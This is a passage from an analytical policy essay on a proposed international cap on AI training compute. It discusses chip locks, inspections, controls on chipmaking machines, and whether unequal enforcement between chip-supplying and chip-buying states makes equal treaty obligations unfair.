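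The technical difficulties are much the same as for licences, since both need secure hardware that the owner cannot easily alter. Until such hardware exists, Scher and colleagues would rely on inspectors. If the technical body decided it could not tell what a cluster was doing, the owner would have to turn the cluster off, and inspectors would make sure it stayed off. A Council member could veto that decision too.

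### Permission to move chipmaking machines

The draft's rule for chipmaking machines would need no new technology. Article VI requires the Executive Council's consensus even for transfers between parties, so a veto here works against a supplier state by letting any Council member block its transfers.

Under the draft, ASML would need the approval of both the United States and China to ship an EUV machine to TSMC's plant in Arizona. The rule also covers transfers within a country, so Applied Materials could not sell a machine for making AI chips to an American factory without Chinese consent. Taken literally, the draft would let either country stop the expansion of chip production in the other. The Council could also limit the number of AI chips the world makes each year.

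This would make it easier for the Dutch to refuse. Under present law, a Dutch government that blocked a shipment to Arizona would be choosing to confront the United States. Under Article VI, it would be keeping a treaty that the United States had signed, and the shipment would need Chinese approval whatever the Dutch wanted. The United States might still retaliate, but it would have a weaker case.

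Two permanent rivals with vetoes could easily reach a deadlock in which neither approved the other's machines. That might serve the treaty's purpose, since fewer new machines would mean fewer new chips, but it would suit China less because China has much more catching up to do. The two governments would probably exchange approvals instead, and countries without a seat would have little to offer in return for approval of their own machines.

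The rule cannot remove machines that a factory already has. It also does not specify whether equipment includes spare parts and servicing, which determine how long a plant can keep running, and the draft leaves a fuller definition to an annex. A state that had decided to break the treaty could ignore the rule for machines made on its own territory. The United States, for example, could seize American etching and deposition machines, though not new lithography machines from the Netherlands.

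### Keeping the chips abroad

Scher and colleagues also suggest placing important AI infrastructure in other countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the treaty. For example, an American company would ship its chips to a data centre in Switzerland and use them over the internet, while international inspectors monitored the building. If the United States broke the cap, the Swiss government could cut off the electricity.

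Companies already rent chips in distant countries, so the engineering is familiar, but the scale would be new. If each H100-equivalent needs about a kilowatt, including cooling, the 14 million that five American companies owned at the end of 2025 would need 14 gigawatts, roughly the output of fourteen large nuclear reactors. Few countries could supply that, so the chips would have to be spread among many hosts. The United States would also be reluctant to process military or intelligence data abroad.

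The host country could physically cut power to the chips, but it would have to face American anger. A country that depends on the United States for its defence might leave the power on, for the same reasons that it might not join an embargo. A hostile host would be more willing to act, but the American government would be unlikely to send its chips there. The host might also be tempted to keep the chips for itself.

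### Refusing to comply or building new chips

All these arrangements face the objection that the United States could refuse to install the locks or send its chips abroad, and nobody could force it to. If it agreed, it could later expel the inspectors and try to remove the locks, or build new chips without them. Taiwan, which has the best factories for making such chips, might try the same.

Shared control would still make a breach slower and more visible. A government that already had unlocked chips could start a forbidden run within hours. If it had to modify hundreds of thousands of chips first, others might have weeks or months to respond. Making new chips would take longer, since an advanced chip usually spends several months in production. Factory monitoring under Article VI should also reveal any change.

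Inspectors monitoring a factory would have to check that new chips had working locks. If one chip in a hundred lacked a working lock, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one such chip. If only one in a thousand lacked one, the sample would have to be about 3,000 for the same chance. Among 2 million chips, that lower rate would mean 2,000 without working locks, enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in six days. Sampling would work only if the test could recognise a faulty lock and the factory could not predict which chips the inspectors would choose.

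The United States would therefore have to consent twice, first to sharing control of its chips and later to not taking that control back. The first is more plausible in a deal that placed Chinese chips under the same control. The second would depend on how long it took to regain control and what other countries could do in the meantime. If removing the locks on the chips took six months, for instance, other countries could impose sanctions or begin their own training runs before the United States gained much from the breach.

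### What American and Chinese experts have proposed

Recent talks between American and Chinese experts have covered smaller steps. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published recommendations from a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes banning AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, protecting energy, finance and healthcare systems, and setting up a military hotline for AI incidents.

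These proposals limit how the two countries use AI, whereas a compute cap would limit what they train. As reported, the proposals include no inspections and no power to disable chips. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different practices. Even with a definition, outsiders would find it hard to check whether a person or a machine had made a decision. With a limit on FLOP, inspectors can at least try to measure the compute used.

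Some forms of shared control would also conflict with these proposals. If China remotely shut down an American data centre that served banks and hospitals, the effect would resemble the attacks on critical infrastructure that Jiang wants to rule out. The two governments would have to agree in advance which data centres contained only AI chips, or keep other services out of the AI data centres. The MIRI draft already includes a request that countries avoid mixing AI chips with other computers, mainly to make monitoring easier.

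Neither government has publicly endorsed the recommendations. The Straits Times reports that both remain wary of measures that could slow their own technology. It also cites doubts about the hotline, because Chinese officials did not answer American calls on an existing line during the February 2023 spy-balloon incident.

In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, is sceptical about larger deals for a related reason. He recalls that in 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, but neither trusted the other to judge what a hacker had intended. He thinks China may see a limit on AI as a covert way to contain it. China is building up its nuclear forces to match the American ones instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and he expects it to treat AI the same way. If he is right, China would be slow to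 open its data centres to inspectors, and the United States would have little reason to give China a switch for American ones.

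## Whether unequal enforcement makes equal obligations unfair

Inspections and shared control would reduce the supplier states' advantage but not remove it. If the United States and Brazil signed the same compute cap, the United States could still break it with fewer consequences. Buyer states might reasonably ask whether such a treaty treats them fairly. Their answer matters because a government that thinks a treaty is rigged is less likely to join it, report smuggled chips or admit inspectors.

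### Equal rules, burdens and penalties

A treaty has formal equality if its written obligations are the same for every party. The parties may still bear different burdens in keeping it and face different penalties for breaking it.

The United States has already tried a formally unequal rule for AI chips. As Woodward and Rogoyski describe it, the Biden administration's January 2025 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies had preferential access, countries under arms embargoes had almost none, and the rest faced limits on how much computing power they could import. Its critics included allies in the middle tier. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

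The MIRI draft's training limits are formally equal, since the ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP applies to the United States as much as to Brazil. But only American and Chinese inspectors can approve medium-sized runs, and Article VII allows less intrusive monitoring of data centres that matter to national security. Scher and colleagues included that exception to make the agreement acceptable to armed forces and intelligence agencies, but they admit it could damage the agreement if other states thought it unfair.

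Burdens are harder to compare. American companies would have to give up training runs they can already carry out, while Brazil has no such runs to stop. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their proposal. But companies could keep using models they trained before the treaty, and by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 limit. A Brazilian company could not train a new general-purpose model on the same scale, and under Article XIII, Brazil would have no right to use another country's model without the owner's permission. The same limit could therefore burden the United States more at first and leave Brazil permanently behind.

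A country's rivals also affect its burden. Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control* reports a statistical study that found smaller powers support arms control less when they have a major-power rival. They tend to lose more by limiting their own weapons than they gain from limits on the rival's. The study found no such pattern among major powers with major-power rivals. Taiwan might judge a compute cap the way smaller powers judge arms control, because it has far fewer other means of defence than China.

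The deterrence inequality gives a rough measure of exposure to penalties. In the earlier example, a buyer state could expect to lose 15.2 from a breach and a self-sufficient supplier only 3.2. Making these losses equal would not necessarily deter both states equally. If the supplier stood to gain 20 from a breach and the buyer 10, an expected loss of 12 for each would deter only the buyer.

### The objection from discrimination

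A critic of the cap could argue as follows:

1. A rule treats states equally only if like breaches have like consequences.
2. Under a cap enforced by chip supply, a buyer's breach leads to a cut-off and a supplier's does not.
3. The cap therefore does not treat buyers and suppliers equally.
4. Binding the suppliers on paper does not end the discrimination.

If the argument is right, a treaty that the suppliers signed would discriminate almost as much as one that exempted them by name.

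The second step is an exaggeration for the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which depend on other countries for essential parts of the supply chain. It is closer to the truth for the United States, which has a huge installed stock of chips and suppliers who fear its retaliation. The first step is a moral claim, which is easiest to test by applying it to cases.

### Ten years of voluntary compliance

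Suppose the United States complies with the cap for ten years, although no one could punish it for a breach. Brazil complies too, partly because it fears losing its chips. Neither state has broken the rule, so there are no breaches to compare. Brazil has given up large training runs and received American restraint in return, as the treaty promised.

The critic could reply that Brazil spent the decade under a threat and the United States did not. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Brazil would likewise have depended on American goodwill.

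Unequal enforcement is a real grievance, but mainly because it creates insecurity. If a supplier that nobody can punish has a 5 percent chance of breaking the cap each year, it has about a 60 percent chance of complying for the whole decade. If the threat of a penalty reduced the yearly risk to 1 percent, the chance would be about 90 percent. Brazil has good reason to want that threat in place, but it would have much less to complain about if the United States complied for ten years than if it broke the cap throughout.

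### Two breaches and one cut-off

If both countries train a model above the limit and the other suppliers cut off only Brazil, the objection is much stronger, although some philosophers would still resist it. In a 1986 defence of the death penalty, Ernest van den Haag argued that a guilty person's punishment does not become unjust because other guilty people escape. On that view, Brazil deserves to lose its chips whatever happens to the United States. Stephen Nathanson, who opposed the death penalty, argued that officials wrong the people they punish if they spare others who are equally guilty for irrelevant reasons.

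The reason for sparing the United States therefore matters. Police who catch only one of two burglars because the other outran them have not discriminated against the one they caught, but they would have if they had let the other go because his father was the mayor. The other suppliers could withhold machines, materials and memory from the United States, so not doing so would be partly a choice. But they would make that choice under pressure, and a Dutch government that feared losing American protection would be less to blame than one that only wanted to keep its sales.

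The treaty's drafters would also bear some responsibility, because they would have chosen withholding chips as the main penalty while knowing that it worked poorly against the strongest party. Unlike police, who cannot control how fast a burglar runs, drafters can add other penalties, or at least avoid giving the violator a say in how the treaty treats everyone else.

### A cap that nobody enforces

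Finally, suppose that neither country is ever punished. The same breach then has the same consequences for both, so nothing is wrong by the critic's first premise. But Brazil is hardly better off, because the United States can use its millions of chips without restraint and Brazil is as exposed as before to any dangers from the resulting models.

Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. If only equality mattered, making the better-off worse off would be an improvement even when nobody gained. Letting Brazil escape its penalty would make the two countries more equal, but it would also weaken a rule that protects them and everyone else.

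The first premise therefore needs to be narrower. Unequal consequences are unfair when governments spare one violator because of its power, though they could have penalised both or written a treaty that did. This objection applies to a cap that relies on chip supply alone for enforcement, but not to every treaty with uneven penalties.

### What an equal rule can achieve

Defenders of the cap can reply that an equal rule is useful even if its penalties are unequal. It would make an American training run above the limit a breach, rather than just a policy that others dislike. Congress would have to write the limit into domestic law, and American prosecutors could then act against American companies that exceeded it. Inspectors could also check their findings against the limit.

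The Chemical Weapons Convention supports this reply. The United States had one of the two largest declared stockpiles, and no other country could have forced it to destroy its weapons. It missed the final deadline of 2012 but finished destroying them in July 2023 under international inspection. The convention set the same duty and deadlines for every party and specified what counted as destruction. However, the American armed forces had little use for ageing chemical weapons, so giving them up was a smaller sacrifice than accepting a compute cap would be.

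The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a less encouraging precedent. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. The other parties must forgo them and accept inspections. In return, Article VI requires every party to pursue "negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had nearly 40,000 nuclear warheads when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, about 70,000 in 1986 and about 12,000 in 2025. The fall after 1986 came mainly from agreements between Washington and Moscow and from the end of the Cold War. The last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. No nuclear-weapon state has ever faced a formal penalty under Article VI, whereas the UN Security Council has sanctioned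 Iraq, Iran and North Korea over their weapons programmes.

Other countries have mostly used the article as a standard for criticism. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must pursue and conclude disarmament negotiations. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, brought cases against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction. The court dismissed those three cases in 2016 without deciding whether anyone had broken the duty. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

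The states without nuclear weapons once had more leverage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, so in 1995 they could have refused to extend it, or extended it only for a fixed period. They agreed to make it permanent in exchange for political promises, including a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Governments completed the test ban treaty in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it three years later, and it has never entered into force. The MIRI draft would be permanent from the start, so buyer states could never bargain over its renewal.

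Meanwhile, the duties of the other states grew. Giovannini and Nelson, two specialists in nuclear arms control, see some truth in the complaint that nuclear governance favours the goals of the nuclear-weapon states. In the two decades they reviewed, governments increasingly built institutions to stop civilian nuclear programmes from turning military. But Giovannini and Nelson doubt that the nuclear-weapon states and campaign groups jointly designed the agenda to produce this result. If they are right, a compute cap could become lopsided without anyone planning it, because officials would keep adding controls where they could enforce them.

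Article VI is also much vaguer than a compute cap. It sets no deadline and no limit on warheads, so a government can claim to be complying while it builds new weapons. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would make a breach far easier to identify. The nuclear record shows that a duty without penalties can last for decades and achieve little, but some of that failure comes from Article VI's vague wording.

### India's objection

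India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered the treaty discriminatory. During the negotiations, it had asked for balanced obligations, under which the nuclear powers would limit their own arsenals as well as preventing new ones. Indian officials later called the treaty "nuclear apartheid". India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and several weapons in 1998.

Part of this complaint would not apply to a formally equal compute cap, because the cap would not divide states into those that may train large models and those that may not. The rest would still apply, because the powerful states would again promise restraint that nobody could easily enforce.

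India's behaviour over chemical weapons suggests that formal equality matters a good deal. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, declared a stockpile it had previously denied having, and finished destroying it in 2009, even though the United States could veto any UN response to an American breach. But nuclear weapons are much more useful than chemical ones against China and Pakistan, so India might have kept them even if the Non-Proliferation Treaty had treated all states alike.

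India also shows that suppliers may relax a penalty for a country they want as a partner. After its 1974 test, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. From 1992 they generally refused to supply countries that did not accept inspections of all their nuclear activities. In 2008 the group exempted India after strong American pressure, although India had neither joined the treaty nor given up its weapons. A large buyer state might similarly escape a chip cut-off if the United States wanted its help against China. Enforcement would then be unequal among buyers as well as between buyers and suppliers.

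### The veto as a legal privilege

Under the UN Charter, all members are sovereign equals, but five of them can veto the Security Council's substantive decisions. The veto is a privilege written into the Charter, unlike the ability to make chips. The United States used its veto to block enforcement of the judgment Nicaragua won against it at the International Court of Justice, and it could likewise block enforcement if it broke a compute cap.

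At the San Francisco conference of 1945, Australia proposed that the great powers should have no veto over efforts to settle disputes peacefully. Ten delegations voted for the proposal, twenty voted against and fifteen abstained. The American senator Tom Connally told the smaller states that they could go home and boast of defeating the veto, but would also have to say they had torn up the Charter, and he then ripped up his copy.

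In *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), the legal scholar Gerry Simpson calls such arrangements "legalised hegemony", meaning that a small group of powerful states has special rights that the others recognise in law. He traces the practice to the Congress of Vienna in 1815. A written privilege at least has known limits and lets the other parties ask for duties in return, unlike an advantage that comes only from power.

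Simpson also examines the Hague conference of 1907, where smaller states blocked such a privilege. The United States, Germany and Britain proposed an international court on which the eight great powers would always have a judge, while other countries took turns. Brazil's delegate, Ruy Barbosa, led the opposition in the name of equality. The conference could not agree on how to choose the judges, so it never created the court. After the First World War, governments created a different court, with judges elected by the League of Nations. The smaller states got better terms, but only after about fifteen years without a court. A dispute over seats on a compute cap's council could cause a similar delay, and AI companies might train far more powerful models in the meantime.

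In *International Law in Times of Hegemony* (2005), the legal scholar Nico Krisch argues that dominant states value international law because it makes their power more stable and acceptable, but that equal rules limit what they can do with it. They therefore try to reshape the law in their favour, or withdraw from it and use their domestic law to control others. The American chip rule of November 2026 fits this description because it binds data centres abroad but not American companies' computing at home. If a compute cap gave the United States no special rights, American leaders might prefer to keep relying on domestic rules like this one.

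Arms control has seldom been free of such privileges. Fehl (2013), in *Unequal power and the institutional design of global governance*, traces its global institutions from 1945 onwards and finds no recent trend towards deeper inequality. Instead, governments have repeatedly replaced one form of inequality with another, or added a new form to the old. A compute cap could continue this pattern by making the training limits equal but the council's votes and the penalties unequal.

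The rules for amending the treaty would be especially unequal under the MIRI draft:

| | UN Charter | Non-Proliferation Treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must approve an amendment? | Two thirds of members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council | A majority of parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states and the parties on the nuclear agency's board | All members of the Executive Council |
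| Does it bind a party that rejects it? | Yes | No | Apparently yes |

Other parties could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council could ignore them. As long as the United States and China were the Council's only members, they could rewrite Brazil's obligations without Brazil's consent. In this respect the draft gives the two governments more power over other states than the UN Charter gives the five permanent members.

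### Whether weak states should support an unequal cap

A second reply is that even an unequal cap may be better for weak states than none. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, offer a way to judge such a cap. They define a legitimate institution as one with the right to make rules and try to secure compliance. It does not have to be fully just, because people disagree too much about justice to make it the test, and because the world needs working institutions to become more just.

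They suggest asking whether an institution avoids serious and persistent injustice, above all violations of basic human rights. They also ask whether it provides benefits that people could not otherwise get and whether its conduct matches its declared procedures and goals. An institution has a stronger claim to support the better it does on each of these criteria.

They argue that powerful states are generally less dangerous to weak states when they act inside an institution than when they act outside it. A cap that restrained the United States only through inspections, law and criticism might still make Brazil safer. People may even have reason to support an institution with serious defects if the alternative is bad enough, and Scher and colleagues think the alternative to their agreement could be human extinction.

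This reply depends on how likely the powerful states are to comply. In the earlier repeated game, each state gets 3 a round if both keep the cap and 1 if both race, while a state that keeps it alone gets 0. With those payoffs, a buyer that must commit in advance does better with a cap only if the other state has more than a one in three chance of keeping it. A buyer with few chips would gain little from racing, so it could accept lower odds. But a cap that restrained everyone except the United States could be worse for other countries than an open race, because it would help the United States dominate them.

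Buchanan and Keohane also hold that an institution loses some of its claim to support if a feasible alternative would do significantly more good and switching to it would not be too burdensome. They also expect a defective institution to have the resources and political will to correct itself. The MIRI draft is weak on this point because only the Executive Council can amend it. Buyers would have to ask the states that benefit from the inequality to remove it.

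The buyers' signatures would not settle whether the terms were fair. Buchanan and Keohane argue that weak democracies hardly have a free choice about joining the World Trade Organization, since they would suffer serious costs outside it. The pressure to join a compute cap would be stronger. Under the MIRI draft, outsiders could not buy AI chips from members, and they would risk sabotage or attack if they owned enough chips to build a dangerous system. Brazil could therefore sign to avoid those consequences even if it thought the terms unfair.

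Defenders of the cap have a third reply, that all international law is unevenly enforced. The International Monetary Fund, for example, lends to countries in financial trouble on condition that they change their policies. The political scientist Randall Stone found that in the 1990s the Fund regularly relaxed enforcement of these conditions for borrowers with rich and powerful patrons. Buchanan and Keohane, however, cite this as a reason to doubt the Fund's legitimacy, because its conduct did not match its own standards. The prevalence of uneven enforcement suggests only that the cap should not have to meet a standard that no other treaty meets, not that uneven enforcement is fair.

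It also matters whom an institution answers to. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank has long been accountable, but mainly to its largest donors. The cap's technical body would have a similar defect, since it would report to the American and Chinese governments and depend on the Council for its budget. Buchanan and Keohane want institutions to justify important decisions publicly and give outsiders the information to challenge them. The UN General Assembly took a small step of this kind in 2022, when it decided to hold a debate whenever a permanent member uses its veto. Under a similar rule, the United States could still block a finding against itself, but it would have to explain why.

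### Releasing buyers from their duties

A treaty could reduce the unfairness by making the buyers' duties depend on the suppliers' conduct. If a supplier broke the cap, the buyers would be released from some or all of their obligations until it complied again. The general law of treaties may already let a state suspend its duties after a sufficiently serious breach. The clause proposed here is new, but it builds on that law by specifying in advance which duties would lapse and for how long. It would need a voting rule like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention so that the accused supplier could not block the finding of breach.

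A full release could seriously damage the cap. Suppose fifty buyer states each had 1,000 H100-equivalents. Each could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days, so together they could complete more than 1,500 such runs a year. If they moved the chips into one cluster, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days. But a buyer with almost no chips would gain nothing from the release.

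A narrower clause would keep the training limit but let buyers acquire chipmaking machines without the Council's permission. It would threaten the supplier with future competition without immediately allowing larger models. Someone would still have to sell the machines, and new plants would take years to build. If the clause worked, it would also create more chip producers, which inspectors would have to monitor and which would be harder to cut off later.

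### Taking away a violator's vote

It would be particularly unfair for a supplier to break the cap and then vote to punish a buyer for the same offence. American and English courts sometimes refuse to help a claimant who has behaved wrongly in the same matter, a principle lawyers call "clean hands". A treaty could similarly suspend a violator's vote on sanctions against other states. This suggestion is also new, and is separate from barring a state from voting on its own case.

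The drawback is that guilty buyers might escape punishment more often, so one American breach could encourage others. The buyer in the earlier example has S at 15, R at 4, p at 0.8 and a gain of 10 from breaking the cap. If a cut-off is 90 percent likely, its expected loss is 14, which deters it. If the United States usually organises such cut-offs and losing its vote reduces the chance to 50 percent, the expected loss falls to 9.2 and the buyer breaks the cap.

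On a two-member Council, the clause would leave China to decide alone while the United States was suspended. The other parties could avoid this by electing a temporary replacement, but the United States would be unlikely to welcome that either. The clause also would not stop American officials from refusing export licences under their own law, but they would lack the treaty's authority for doing so, and other suppliers would have no treaty duty to do the same.

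### Guaranteeing supply to states that comply

Buyers who have done nothing wrong also have reason to fear losing their chip supply. The MIRI draft presumes that the technical body will approve chip transfers between parties, but it doesn't require anyone to sell. Woodward and Rogoyski note that when the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, it had published no criteria for the decision and at first made no exception for allies.

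Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access to advanced AI. A new suggestion is to extend this idea to chips under a compute cap by entitling each complying state to a minimum supply. The guarantee would compensate buyers for accepting a penalty that suppliers largely escape. It would also increase S, because a buyer that could count on future chips would have more to lose by breaking the cap.

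A promise alone might not convince them. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States, because the Americans could deny access to GPS in a crisis. A physical reserve would be more reassuring. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of uranium for reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, and a country can buy from it if its normal supply fails for political reasons. Chips would make a poorer reserve than uranium because they go out of date. If the world's computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 each year, a fixed reserve's share of it would fall by about 85 percent in two years.

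Guaranteed supply would also make the cap harder to enforce, because a state would still have its chips after a breach. A state that received 20,000 H100-equivalents a year for five years would have up to 100,000, far more than it needed for a breach. Inspectors would have more sites to watch, and suppliers could not quietly slow deliveries to a country they suspected of a breach but had no proof against. The guarantee would therefore have to depend on continuous monitoring and let an independent body briefly suspend deliveries while it investigated.

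Powerful states might accept some of these limits to win support. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* argues that powerful states write protections for weaker ones into founding treaties because cooperation works less well when weaker states do not join willingly. But Scher and colleagues expect that a determined coalition led by the United States and China could bring in most other countries or suppress their AI development. If so, the average country that buys chips would have little bargaining power. Countries whose help inspectors needed would have more. Singapore and Malaysia, where American officials already worry about chip smuggling, could ask for good terms in return for opening their warehouses and customs records.
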